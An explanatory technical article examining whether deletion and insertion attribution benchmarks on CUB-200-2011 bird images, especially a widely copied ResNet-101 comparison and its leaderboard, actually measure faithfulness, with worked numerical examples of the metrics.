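# Attribution benchmarks on CUB-200-2011 bird images and whether they measure faithfulness

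## The bird dataset, the classifier and the attribution map

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a probability for each of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks with millions of learned numbers, and inspecting those numbers does not explain why a photograph was assigned to one class rather than another. An attribution method tries to explain the classifier's output for a chosen class by producing a map that scores each pixel or region of the image by how much it mattered to that output. The many existing methods often produce different maps for the same photograph, so researchers need a way to tell which methods are better.

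In *Less Is More*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) published a widely copied comparison of attribution methods on photographs of birds. They ran the methods on a ResNet-101, a standard neural network for images, trained to distinguish the 200 species in the CUB-200-2011 dataset. They then ranked the methods by how the network's confidence drops when the marked regions are removed and recovers when they are restored. The meaning of such a ranking depends a good deal on the photographs and the network.

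### CUB-200-2011

CUB-200-2011, short for Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, holds 11,788 photographs. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) describe how they built it. They took a list of species from an online field guide and searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for each one. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, then filtered the results. Most species have 60 photographs, and a typical one measures about 500 by 500 pixels.

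Workers from the same marketplace annotated the photographs. Every photograph has a bounding box, which is a rectangle around the bird, and the positions of 15 body parts such as the beak, the crown and the tail. Five workers per photograph clicked on each part or marked it as hidden, and the dataset records the median of their clicks. The annotations also include 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups. The group for belly colour, for instance, has 15 colours. Most attributes describe the colour, pattern or shape of one particular part, so an attribute such as "blue belly" corresponds to a specific place in the image.

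An earlier release, CUB-200, came out in 2010 with the same number of species. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists it as having 6,033 images, or about 30 per species. The 2011 release roughly doubled the number of images and added the part positions. Papers sometimes cite the wrong release. For example, Chen and colleagues name CUB-200-2011 but cite the 2010 technical report.

The standard split puts 5,994 photographs in the training set and 5,794 in the test set, or about 30 and 29 per species. Some authors call the test set a validation set. *Beyond Frequency* (2025), a paper on bird and vehicle recognition, lists the 5,794 images as validation data, and Chen and colleagues write "validation set" in most places and "test set" in one. The split has no separate set for tuning, so anyone who tunes an attribution method's settings on the "validation set" is probably tuning on the same images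 later used to evaluate it.

Identifying the species in these photographs was very hard in 2011 and is much easier now. Wah and colleagues got 10.3% of species right from whole photographs, and 17.3% when they gave their program the true part positions. (Guessing gets 0.5%.) *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (2014) notes that most methods of the time used the boxes and part positions in training. *Spatial Transformer Networks* (2015) reported 82.3% for an ordinary network pretrained on ImageNet, a large general-purpose photo collection, and then trained on the birds with species labels alone. *A Dataset is Worth 1 MB* (2026) gives 97.71% for a modern network, but it used its own smaller test split, so the figure is not comparable with the others. Training on labels alone matters for attribution because the network never receives the part positions, so they can serve as independent information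 about where things are in the picture.

### Why birds

Fine-grained classification means telling apart classes that look much alike. Some birds are easy to distinguish, such as a pelican and a sparrow, but Wah and colleagues point out that many sparrow species are nearly indistinguishable even for expert birdwatchers. The chipping sparrow and the clay-colored sparrow, both among the dataset's 200 species, are small brown birds with streaked backs and plain undersides. The chipping sparrow has a dark line through the eye to the bill, while the clay-colored sparrow has a pale patch between the eye and the bill. That patch may cover only a handful of pixels once the photograph is shrunk to the size a network accepts.

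People who do not know the birds are bad at naming them. In *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015) asked Mechanical Turk workers to pick a bird's name from fewer than 40 candidates, with galleries of example pictures to help. Pooling ten workers' answers for each photograph still left an error rate above 30%. A single answer from an experienced amateur birdwatcher was more accurate than the ten pooled answers.

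The same difficulty makes the dataset attractive for testing attribution. If the task is to tell dogs from trucks, almost any piece of the dog will do, and it is hard to fault a map that covers the dog vaguely. With the two sparrows the deciding evidence is small and sits in one place, and birdwatchers have a name for it. A map that highlights the tail would be suspicious. Researchers can also use the part positions to grade maps, although the annotation is coarser than a field guide: none of the 15 points marks the patch between eye and bill, and the nearest ones are the eye and the beak. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, used the dataset to compare five general-purpose attribution methods with five networks that produce maps of their own as part of their design. ("Saliency map" is another name for an attribution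 map.)

However, the network may not tell two species apart by the same mark a birdwatcher uses. Training rewarded it for producing the right label, whatever cues it used, and some of the dataset's defects provide other cues.

### Defects of the data

Experts from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology checked the entire dataset for Van Horn and colleagues and found 494 labelling errors. In 252 cases the photograph shows something outside the 200 species, and in 242 it shows a different one of the 200. Van Horn and colleagues put the error rate at about 4.4%, though 494 out of 11,788 images is 4.2%.

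Wrong labels hardly matter for training. In their experiments, mislabeling 5 to 15% of the training images raised the test error by only about 1%. Wrong labels in the test set are worse, because a network that identifies a mislabeled bird correctly is counted as wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, about 240 test photographs are mislabeled. Chen and colleagues' main comparison uses only photographs that the network classified correctly, which should exclude most of the bad labels. They also ran a second experiment on 400 misclassified photographs to find out which regions had misled the network. Bad labels should be overrepresented in that set, and for some of the photographs the label may be wrong rather than the network's answer.

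Experts who labelled the raw Flickr results found that the workers who filtered them had also wrongly thrown out an average of 11.6% of the correct images of each species, and these tended to be the difficult ones. The dataset therefore leans towards birds that are easy to make out, and a ranking of attribution methods on it may not hold for poor photographs.

Researchers commonly train a network on ImageNet before they adapt it to birds. ImageNet's photographs also came from web searches, and Caltech warns on CUB's download page that the two datasets overlap, so a network may already have trained on some of the test images. The overlap seems to be tiny. *Spatial Transformer Networks* reports that 22 of the 5,794 test images are also in ImageNet's training set, and its bird classifier still reached 84.0% accuracy with those images removed. In *Overlap Between ImageNet and CUB*, the blogger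 guopei compared file checksums, confirmed the 22 and found one more pair.

*A Dataset is Worth 1 MB* reports even fewer matches, only 2 between all of CUB-200-2011 and a version of ImageNet with 14.2 million images. This count is less reliable than the older ones. A larger collection should produce more matches, and the search accepted only near-perfect pixel-by-pixel matches, so it would have missed resized or recompressed copies. Even 23 photographs are only about 0.4% of the test set, too few to change an average much.

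The defect that matters most for attribution, the correlation between background and species, is also the least measured. People photograph birds where they live, so albatrosses and terns appear over water and woodpeckers on tree trunks. Wah and colleagues mention varied backgrounds as one reason why photographs of a single species differ, but neither they nor Van Horn and colleagues measured how well the background predicts the species. For a network that learns from labels alone, open water is as good a clue as the shape of a bill if it appears with the right species often enough. Test accuracy would not reveal that the network relies on the water, because the test photographs came from the same Flickr searches as the training photographs and show the same species over water.

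### What the network outputs

ResNet-101 is a network of 101 layers that dates from 2016. Chen and colleagues' version takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Its layers reduce the image step by step to a grid of 7 by 7 cells with 2,048 numbers in each cell. The network averages these numbers over the grid, and a final layer combines the averages into 200 scores, one per species. The scores are called logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_{200}$ into probabilities:

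$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{200} e^{z_j}}$$

Each $p_c$ lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to 1. Training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_c$, where $c$ is the labelled species.

Because the probabilities have to add up to 1, each of them depends on all 200 logits. Suppose the chipping sparrow has a logit of 6, the clay-colored sparrow has 4 and the other 198 species have 0. The chipping sparrow's probability is then 0.61. If a change to the image raises the clay-colored sparrow's logit to 6 and affects no other logit, the chipping sparrow's probability drops to 0.40. A fall in a species' probability can therefore mean that the image contains less evidence for that species or more evidence for another. Softmax also has no output for "no bird", so even a plain black rectangle gets 200 probabilities that add up to 1.

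### What an attribution map is

An attribution map assigns a number to each pixel or region of one image, for one classifier and one class. Software usually displays it as a heat map over the photograph. The map explaining the network's score of 0.61 for the chipping sparrow is different from the map explaining its score of 0.08 for the clay-colored sparrow on the same photograph.

Chen and colleagues divide attribution methods into white-box and black-box methods. White-box methods use the network's internals. The simplest computes how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a popular white-box method, weights the numbers in a late layer's grid. With a ResNet-101 this is usually the 7-by-7 grid, so the maps look like soft blobs when stretched over the photograph. Black-box methods need only the network's output. RISE repeatedly hides random parts of the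 image and gives high scores to regions that tend to be visible when the class probability is high. The two kinds of method can disagree about a photograph even when both work as intended, because the effect of slightly changing a pixel and the effect of hiding a whole region are different quantities.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Faithfulness and plausibility are two ways an attribution map can be good, and they are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how well the importance the map assigns to image regions matches their actual influence on the model. Chen and colleagues similarly describe it as consistency between the explanation and the model's decision-making process. Plausibility is how well the map matches what a person thinks the model should look at.

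If a network recognises an albatross by the water around it, a faithful attribution map highlights the water and not the bird. The map correctly shows that the network relies on the background, though a birdwatcher would think the attribution method was broken. Another method might outline the bird and highlight its bill. That map would mislead anyone who wants to find out whether the classifier can be trusted. A birdwatcher would approve of it, then be surprised when the network failed on an albatross sitting on its nest.

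Faithfulness and plausibility are hard to separate on CUB-200-2011, partly because a faithful map will also be plausible if the network relies on the bird. A map may highlight a sparrow's face because the network used the face or because the attribution method tends to highlight whatever is in the foreground, and we can't tell which from the photograph alone.

Plausibility is easier to test than faithfulness. Researchers can ask people whether a map looks plausible, but nobody knows in advance what an ordinarily trained network relied on, so there is nothing to check the map against. In 2022, Gomez and colleagues observed that the field had not agreed on how to evaluate attribution methods. They added that studies with human users are expensive and hard to design, which had pushed researchers towards scores that can be computed without human judgement. Chen and colleagues report two such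 scores, deletion and insertion, and present them as measures of faithfulness. The scores track the class probability as the image loses or regains its highest-ranked regions. Gomez and colleagues had examined the same two scores on the same bird dataset and judged them "insufficient by themselves".

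## How deletion and insertion scores are computed

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced deletion and insertion scores in *RISE* (2018), along with the RISE method, which hides random parts of an image. At the time, researchers mostly judged attribution maps against human annotations. In the pointing game, for example, a map scores a hit if its highest point lies inside a box that a person drew around the object. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko objected that such tests only measure how well a map matches the annotation. If a network recognises cars partly by the road under them, these tests penalise a correct map for highlighting the road. Maps in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020), by Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, suggest that programs that locate objects in photographs also rely on context, using the tap to find a sink and the ski poles to find skis.

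In the RISE paper, Petsiuk and colleagues instead changed the image and measured how the network's output changed. If a region caused the decision, removing it should change the decision, so the test doesn't require anyone to judge which region ought to matter. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) reports that Samek and colleagues had already replaced blocks of pixels with random noise, most important first, but stopped after about a sixth of the image. Petsiuk and colleagues continued until none of the photograph was left. They also added the opposite test, which rebuilds the photograph starting with its most important pixels.

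Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *Poly-CAM*, used deletion and insertion scores to evaluate their attribution method, but warned that the scores should never replace looking at the maps, which they called the "golden standard". This again makes plausibility to a human viewer the final criterion.

### The procedure

The deletion score needs a network, a photograph, an attribution map and a class, usually the class that the network predicts for the intact photograph. The computation goes as follows:

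1. Sort the pixels or regions of the photograph by attribution, highest first.
2. Run the network on the intact photograph and record the probability of the class.
3. Replace the highest-ranked batch of pixels with the fill (black, in RISE) and record the probability of the same class again.
4. Repeat with the next batch until only fill is left.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of the image removed, and take the area under the curve.

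Many methods give a colour pixel three attributions, one each for red, green and blue, so step 1 requires choosing how to combine them. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) averages the three. *FRInGe* (2026) takes the largest absolute value, so a pixel that counts strongly against the class ranks as high as one that counts just as strongly for it.

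A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, and removing them one at a time would take that many runs of the network. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which still uses the official RISE code, removes 502 pixels at each step, or about 1% of the image, so each photograph takes about 100 runs.

The insertion score starts from an image without the evidence, which in the RISE paper is a heavily blurred copy of the photograph. It then restores the original pixels from the highest-ranked to the lowest and again takes the area under the curve of class probability.

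Let $n$ be the number of batches, $p_k$ the class probability after removing the first $k$ batches, and $q_k$ the class probability after restoring the first $k$. The two scores are then

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{p_{k-1}+p_k}{2}, \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{q_{k-1}+q_k}{2}.$$

Each term in the sums is the average height of the curve over one step, so each step contributes the area of a trapezoid of width $1/n$. Both scores lie between 0 and 1. A good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Benchmarks average each score over many photographs.

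A deletion score is roughly the fraction of pixels that must be removed before the network stops recognizing the object. Hama and colleagues, for example, interpret a score of 0.27 for an albatross photograph from CUB-200-2011 to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed. This reading would be exact if the probability stayed at 1 until that fraction of the pixels was gone and then dropped straight to 0, but most curves slope.

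### A four-region example

Take an invented photograph of a bird with four regions of equal size: head, wing, branch and sky. An attribution map ranks them in that order, and the fill is black for both scores. Suppose the network gives the correct species these probabilities:

| Step | Removed so far | Probability | Restored so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 0.90 | nothing | 0.01 |
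| 1 | head | 0.20 | head | 0.60 |
| 2 | head, wing | 0.10 | head, wing | 0.80 |
| 3 | head, wing, branch | 0.05 | head, wing, branch | 0.88 |
| 4 | everything | 0.01 | everything | 0.90 |

For deletion, the average heights over the four steps are 0.55, 0.15, 0.075 and 0.03. They add up to 0.805, and dividing by four gives a deletion score of 0.201. For insertion, the averages are 0.305, 0.70, 0.84 and 0.89. They add up to 2.735, and dividing by four gives an insertion score of 0.684.

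Removing the head lowers the probability to 0.20, so the prediction depends on it. The head alone gives a probability of 0.60, so it is also close to sufficient. In general, a low deletion score means that the top-ranked regions were necessary for the prediction, and a high insertion score means that they were close to sufficient.

The first step accounts for most of the deletion score here, 0.55 of the total of 0.805. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) notes that the first steps largely determine both scores. Part of that first step does not depend on the map, because the intact photograph's probability of 0.90 enters the sum with half weight whatever the deletion order. This adds 0.1125 to the score, more than half of the 0.201. With 100 steps, it would add only 0.0045.

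### Reversing the order

The same four regions can also be removed in the opposite order, starting with the sky. Removing the sky leaves the head, wing and branch, and the insertion column already lists the probability for that image as 0.88. Removing the branch leaves the head and wing, at 0.80. Removing the wing leaves the head, at 0.60, and removing the head leaves a black image, at 0.01. This sequence is the insertion curve in reverse, so the area is again 0.684.

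This holds for any network and any number of regions, as long as both scores use the same fill. Restoring the first $k$ regions of an order produces exactly the same image as removing the other $n-k$ regions, and the reversed order removes those first. If $\pi$ is an order and $\bar\pi$ its reverse, then

$$\text{Insertion}(\pi) = \text{Deletion}(\bar\pi).$$

Gevaert and colleagues state the same identity, provided that removal continues until no pixels are left. With their formulas it is only approximate, because their sums leave out the starting image, which is the photograph for deletion and the blank image for insertion. The two sides therefore differ by $(p_0-p_n)/n$. This difference is negligible with thousands of steps, but it would be 0.22 in the four-region example. The trapezoid formula makes the identity exact by giving both end points half weight.

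The expected insertion and deletion scores of a random order are therefore equal. The average insertion score over all 24 orders of the four regions equals the average deletion score over the reversed orders. Reversing all 24 orders gives the same 24 orders, so the two averages over the original orders are equal. Hama and colleagues prove the equivalent result for functions in general, however the inputs interact.

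If each region adds a fixed amount to the probability, a random order scores on average halfway between the two end points, which is 0.455 in the example. But regions often work together or duplicate each other, and then the average can be higher or lower. Suppose an image has two regions. If the network needs both, the insertion curve goes 0, 0, 1 in either order, and the area is 0.25. If either region is enough, the curve goes 0, 1, 1 and the area is 0.75. The second score is three times the first, although neither order contains any information about importance. Hama and colleagues derive the general formula, in which regions that the network needs together lower the expected area and regions that can replace each other raise it.

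A benchmark has to measure the random baseline, because it can't be worked out from the end points alone. The main comparison in the RISE paper has no random row. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50, its four methods have deletion scores from 0.108 to 0.142 and insertion scores from 0.662 to 0.727, and RISE is the best on both. These figures rank the methods, but they don't show how much better than chance any of them is. *Look at the Variance!* includes a random row in its insertion results, from 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Occlusion, which slides a patch over the image and records how far the class score drops, did worse than random in three of the four comparisons. In one of those three, Occlusion scored 0.154, random scored 0.233 and RISE scored 0.546. *Transparency Techniques for Neural Networks trained on Writer Identification and Writer Verification* (2025) also compares its maps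 of handwriting with random deletion and insertion.

Englebert and colleagues proposed a combined score, insertion minus deletion. When both parts use the same fill, zero is a natural reference point because the score averages zero over all orders. In the example, the original order scores 0.48 and the reversed one scores −0.48, so a map with a negative combined score would have scored higher with its order reversed.

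### When the two scores want different orders

The best order for deleting regions of an image is not always the best order for inserting them. Suppose a photograph has three equal regions, two wings with the same white bar and a tail. The network gives the species a probability of 0.90 if it sees the tail and at least one wing, 0.80 if it sees one or both wings without the tail, 0.50 if it sees only the tail, and 0 if everything is black.

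The best order for deletion is wing, wing, tail, because the network can detect the bar until both wings are removed. This order scores 0.617 on deletion and 0.683 on insertion. The best order for insertion is wing, tail, wing, because the second wing adds nothing once the first is visible. This order scores 0.717 on both metrics, which is the best possible insertion score but the worst possible deletion score for this photograph.

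A map that gives the two wings equal importance and ranks the tail last seems reasonable. It also agrees with the Shapley value, a standard measure from game theory that averages a region's effect over every order in which the regions could appear. Each wing has a Shapley value of 0.33 and the tail has 0.23. Hama and colleagues construct a similar case with three inputs, in which the Shapley ranking again does not give the largest area. They also show that the conflict disappears in simpler models, where each input contributes a fixed amount to a total and the output rises with that total, but image networks are rarely that simple. Birds are roughly symmetrical and many of their markings come in pairs, so a map can get a lower insertion score for correctly giving equal importance to two copies of the same marking.

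### Black for deletion, blur for insertion

The RISE paper starts insertion from a blurred image but replaces deleted pixels with a constant colour. If insertion started from a plain canvas, the first restored pixels could form a shape with sharp edges, and the network might classify an oval patch as a balloon. Starting from a blurred image avoids the sharp edges. For deletion, blurring a small region removes too little, because a good network can infer the missing detail from the surroundings and from what remains visible through the blur. The paper also mentions that the blurred start gives higher insertion scores "for all methods".

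With two fills, the reversal identity fails because the two tests no longer use the same images. After one insertion step, the input is a sharp head in a blurred scene. Deleting in the reverse order eventually leaves a sharp head on black, which may get a different probability. The two curves share only the intact photograph. If the fully blurred image gets a probability of 0.30, the insertion curve starts at 0.30 instead of 0.01, whatever the map, while the deletion curve still ends at 0.01. A random order no longer has equal expected insertion and deletion scores, so zero is no longer a meaningful reference point for insertion minus deletion.

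An albatross photograph from Hama and colleagues shows that using different fills for deletion and insertion can hide a failure that a single fill would reveal. Their network was an EfficientNet-B0 trained on ImageNet, and their map ranked the bird's face highest, especially the eye and the beak. With black fill for both scores, deletion was 0.270 and insertion was 0.201. By the reversal identity, the reversed order would have had a deletion score of 0.201. Lower is better for deletion, so the map did worse than its own reverse. It also did worse with blurred fill for both, where deletion was 0.981 and insertion was 0.740. The RISE convention would report the black deletion score with the blurred insertion score, 0.270 and 0.740, and the map would look very good. This is only one photograph and one network, so we can conclude little from it about the attribution method.

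Both conventions are still in use. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* starts insertion from a blur, as RISE does, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the scores with zeros for deletion and a blur for insertion. *FRInGe* uses one blurred copy for both. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) starts insertion from a black image. It argues that deletion is the better test because it removes the top-ranked regions while the image still resembles the original, whereas insertion tests those regions in an image that is almost entirely black. The argument is reasonable for the early steps, but with a shared fill deletion ends at the same black image, so both tests cover the full range between the photograph and black. The choice of fill can also change which method scores best, as *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found for deletion.

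### Only the ranking counts

The computation uses the attribution map only to sort the regions. Any change to the map that keeps the regions in the same order leaves both scores unchanged.

Gomez and colleagues showed this on a CUB-200-2011 photograph. They started with a map from Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each pattern in a late layer by the class probability the network outputs when it is given only the matching parts of the image. They multiplied the map's values by a coefficient and applied a softmax. A larger coefficient concentrates the map on its highest points without changing the order of its values. The four maps in their figure range from a broad highlight to a narrow one but have identical deletion and insertion scores.

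The broad map suggests that the network used much of the bird, and the narrow one suggests that it used a single spot. At most one of them can have the proportions right, and the scores don't show which. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) states the usual inference that an explanation is faithful to the network if its insertion score is high and its deletion score is low. Even if the tests worked perfectly, they could only support the weaker claim that the map puts the regions in a good order. Faithfulness also concerns how much more important one region is than another.

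The experiments in *Making Sense of Dependence* suggest that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. Sharpness itself cannot affect either score, because both depend only on how the map orders the pixels. But the experiments varied the size of the grid that the method uses to divide the image, and changing the grid changes the order of the pixels as well as the look of the map.

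### Sparsity and the two correlation measures

Gomez and colleagues proposed three further measures that do use the attribution values. Sparsity measures how concentrated a map is. They first rescale the map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, and then take

$$\text{Sparsity} = \frac{1}{\text{mean of the rescaled map}}.$$

A map with one bright spot has a low mean and therefore a high sparsity. Among the five general-purpose methods, sparsity on CUB-200-2011 ranged from 5.28 for Grad-CAM to 8.54 for Ablation-CAM. The formula does not use the network's output, so a map can be very sparse and entirely wrong. Gomez and colleagues accept this and offer sparsity as a supplement to the other scores.

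The other two measures concern calibration, by which they mean that attributions should be proportional to effects. If one region has twice the attribution of another, it should have twice the effect on the class score. Deletion correlation runs the deletion test, notes how far the probability falls at each step, and computes the linear correlation between those falls and the attributions of the regions removed. Insertion correlation does the same with the rises in the insertion test. If $s_k$ is the attribution of the $k$-th region, then

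$$\text{DC} = \operatorname{corr}(s_k,\; p_{k-1}-p_k), \qquad \text{IC} = \operatorname{corr}(s_k,\; q_k-q_{k-1}).$$

In the four-region example, the falls are 0.70, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.04, and the rises are 0.59, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. The table compares two invented maps that rank the regions in the same order:

| | Broad map | Narrow map |
|---|---|---|
| Head, wing, branch, sky | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.970, 0.015, 0.010, 0.005 |
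| Deletion score | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| Insertion score | 0.684 | 0.684 |
| Sparsity | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Deletion correlation | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Insertion correlation | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The narrow map fits the deletion test almost perfectly because nearly all of the drop in probability comes from removing the head. It fits the insertion test less well because the wing matters more there. Removing the wing after the head lowers the probability by only 0.10, but restoring it after the head raises the probability by 0.20. A region's effect depends on what else is visible, so there is no single effect for its attribution to match. Correlation is also a weaker requirement than the proportionality that Gomez and colleagues have in mind. Adding 10 to every value of the broad map would make the head and the sky look almost equally important without changing either correlation.

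On CUB-200-2011, the insertion correlations were all close to zero, from −0.12 for Grad-CAM to 0.04 for ProtoTree, a network that produces its own maps. ProtoTree's correlation was the only positive one. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the attributions reflect a region's effect on the class score about as well as random values would. They add that this does not make the maps bad, because nobody had designed attribution methods to be calibrated.

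The shape of the insertion curves may explain part of the result. Gomez and colleagues ran the five general-purpose methods on a ResNet-50 and got insertion scores of only 0.16 to 0.27, even though they divide each curve by its highest value before taking the area, which the RISE procedure does not do. Areas that small mean that the probability stayed low through most of the restoration and rose late, when the regions being restored had low attributions, which lowers the correlation.

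The deletion correlations were higher, from 0.10 for ProtoPNet, another network that produces its own maps, to 0.57 for RISE, but they may overstate how faithful the maps are. The test removes regions in order of attribution, starting with the highest. If blacking out almost any part of the bird makes the probability collapse, the large drops all come in the first few steps, which also have the highest attributions. Even a random map could then get a positive correlation, and Gomez and colleagues report no results for a random map.

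Sensitivity-n, an older measure that Ancona and colleagues published in 2018, avoids this problem. As Gevaert and colleagues describe it, the measure removes random sets of $n$ pixels, usually 100 sets, and correlates the total attribution of each set with the drop in the network's output. The attribution map does not determine which pixels are removed first, so an early collapse cannot create a correlation by itself. Sensitivity-n already tested much the same property as the later measure from Gomez and colleagues, who believed that theirs was the first objective measure of calibration. Sensitivity-n is weaker on large images, where 100 random sets are a tiny sample of all the possible ones, so Gevaert and colleagues also tried a version that removes whole segments instead of single pixels.

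## The ResNet-101 comparison and what its rankings show

The scores in the widely copied bird comparison come from one experiment, in which Chen and colleagues tested their own attribution method, SMDL, against six older ones. SMDL searches for an order of regions that keeps the network confident. A leaderboard later listed the results along with scores for a seventh older method, which are not in the paper.

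### The 600 photographs

Chen and colleagues selected 600 photographs that their ResNet-101 classified correctly, three of each species. This is about a tenth of the test set. They ran the experiments with Xplique, an open-source library of attribution methods and tools for scoring them. They therefore tested all the methods on the same network with the same scoring code, which removes many of the reasons scores differ between papers.

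Chen and colleagues leave out some details that a replication would need. They state that they picked the photographs at random for their two face datasets, but for the birds they state only that they selected three per species. Their implementation notes give SMDL's settings but not those of the older methods, such as how many random masks RISE used. Their code page offers two ResNet-101 networks for birds, one marked "new", and does not link either to the published scores.

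One practical reason to leave out misclassified photographs is that the correct species usually has a low probability to begin with, so it has little room to fall. Chen and colleagues give this reason in a 2025 follow-up paper for dropping the deletion score on misclassified images. However, people often want an explanation precisely because a network got something wrong, and the 600 photographs can't show which method to trust in those cases. The 600 photographs are probably also easier for attribution. Chen and colleagues note that correctly classified photographs in this dataset tend to lack complex interactions between regions, so a method that treats regions separately loses little.

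The ranking does change on misclassified photographs. For their experiment on 400 of these, two per species, Chen and colleagues asked each method which regions supported the correct species. The 2024 paper left RISE out of this test, but the follow-up included it, for three networks. The insertion scores were:

| Method | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNetV2-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.2238 | 0.2573 | 0.2274 |
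| SMDL | 0.1772 | 0.1922 | 0.1748 |
| HSIC | 0.1446 | 0.1635 | 0.1611 |

RISE is slightly behind SMDL on the correctly classified photographs but clearly ahead on the misclassified ones, on all three networks. SMDL did better on another measure, the highest probability that the correct species reaches while the regions are being restored. On the ResNet-101, this probability averaged 0.4513 for SMDL and 0.3807 for RISE, though RISE was ahead on EfficientNetV2-M. Neither measure tests how well the methods explain the network's wrong answer, because both follow the probability of the correct species.

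### The leaderboard

Papers With Code 2's *Image Attribution on CUB-200-2011* lists eight methods. Papers With Code 2 is a community site built from an archive of Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results from machine-learning papers into ranked lists. The table gives its scores, with ranks that count 1 as best on both measures:

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Deletion rank | Insertion rank | Squared rank difference |
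|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMDL | 0.0613 | 0.7262 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| HSIC | 0.0647 | 0.6843 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| RISE | 0.0665 | 0.7193 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Saliency | 0.0682 | 0.6585 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.0728 | 0.0422 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0810 | 0.7224 | 6 | 2 | 16 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.1016 | 0.6763 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| LIME | 0.1070 | 0.6812 | 8 | 5 | 9 |

Papers With Code 2 reverses the deletion ranks because it labels the deletion score "higher is better". LIME, which has the worst deletion score, is therefore first, and SMDL is last. The label for insertion is correct, and SMDL is first there. The site makes the same mistake on *Image Attribution on CelebA*, a leaderboard for photographs of celebrities' faces, where Grad-CAM is first for deletion with the worst score, 0.2865, and Integrated Gradients is last with the best, 0.068.

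Anyone who picks the top entry on the deletion list therefore gets its worst method. The error also affects the site's own totals. Papers With Code 2 lists *SMDL-Attribution (ICLR version)* as best on 6 of its 12 benchmarks, and those 6 presumably exclude bird deletion, although SMDL has the best result there.

### How the seven older methods order the regions

Saliency, a method from 2013, ranks pixels by the size of the gradient, which is how fast the class score changes with the pixel's colour. The high-ranked pixels are usually scattered across the image. Tiny changes to these pixels affect the class score most, but removing other pixels may lower it more.

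Integrated Gradients, from 2017, gradually turns a blank image, usually a black one, into the photograph and averages each pixel's gradient along the way. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel and the blank. If $x$ is the photograph, $b$ the blank image and $f$ the class score, the attribution of pixel value $i$ is

$$A_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + t(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

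The attributions add up to $f(x)-f(b)$, so they divide the change in the score among the pixels. A pixel that matches the blank gets zero. With a black blank, a bird's pure black markings therefore get no attribution, even if the network depends on them.

The network's final convolutional layer outputs 2,048 channels, each a 7-by-7 grid. Grad-CAM weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score over it, adds the channels together and sets negative totals to zero. The result is smooth when stretched to the size of the image, so neighbouring pixels have similar ranks, and ranks fall with distance from one or a few centres.

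LIME divides the photograph into segments of similar colour and makes many copies with random segments hidden. It fits a linear formula that predicts the network's output from which segments are visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each segment's coefficient is its attribution, so all pixels in a segment share a rank.

Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of formula but weights the copies differently, so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. The two methods are next to each other in both rankings, as expected from their similar procedures.

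RISE scores a region by the average class probability over the masked copies of the image in which that region is visible, without fitting a formula. Its masks are coarse and have soft edges, so the resulting map is smooth.

HSIC (Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion) also uses random masks. It measures the statistical dependence between a region's visibility and the network's output, and can detect nonlinear relationships. This measure has no sign, so a region that lowers the class probability can rank as high as one that raises it.

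### Small gaps and no intervals

Chen and colleagues report scores to four decimal places but give no confidence intervals, and several gaps between methods are tiny. On insertion, SMDL leads Grad-CAM by 0.0038, and Grad-CAM leads RISE by 0.0031. On deletion, the best four methods are separated by 0.0034, 0.0018 and 0.0017.

A rough calculation suggests that SMDL's lead over Grad-CAM could be due to chance. Suppose a method's insertion score varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is a guess. The standard error of its average over 600 photographs would then be $0.2/\sqrt{600}$, or about 0.008, twice SMDL's lead. But all the methods were scored on the same photographs, and a photograph that is hard for one method is probably hard for the others, so part of the variation cancels out when two methods are compared. If their scores had a correlation of 0.9 across photographs,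 the standard error of the difference between their averages would be about 0.0037, and SMDL's lead would still be only about one standard error.

*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) does report a spread for the same dataset, with a ResNet-50. Its Grad-CAM scores, converted to the scale used here, are 0.508 ± 0.015 for insertion and 0.055 ± 0.004 for deletion. The paper's ImageNet scores have no ±, so the spread may come from training the bird network several times. On both measures, the spread is larger than the gaps between the leading methods in Chen and colleagues' comparison.

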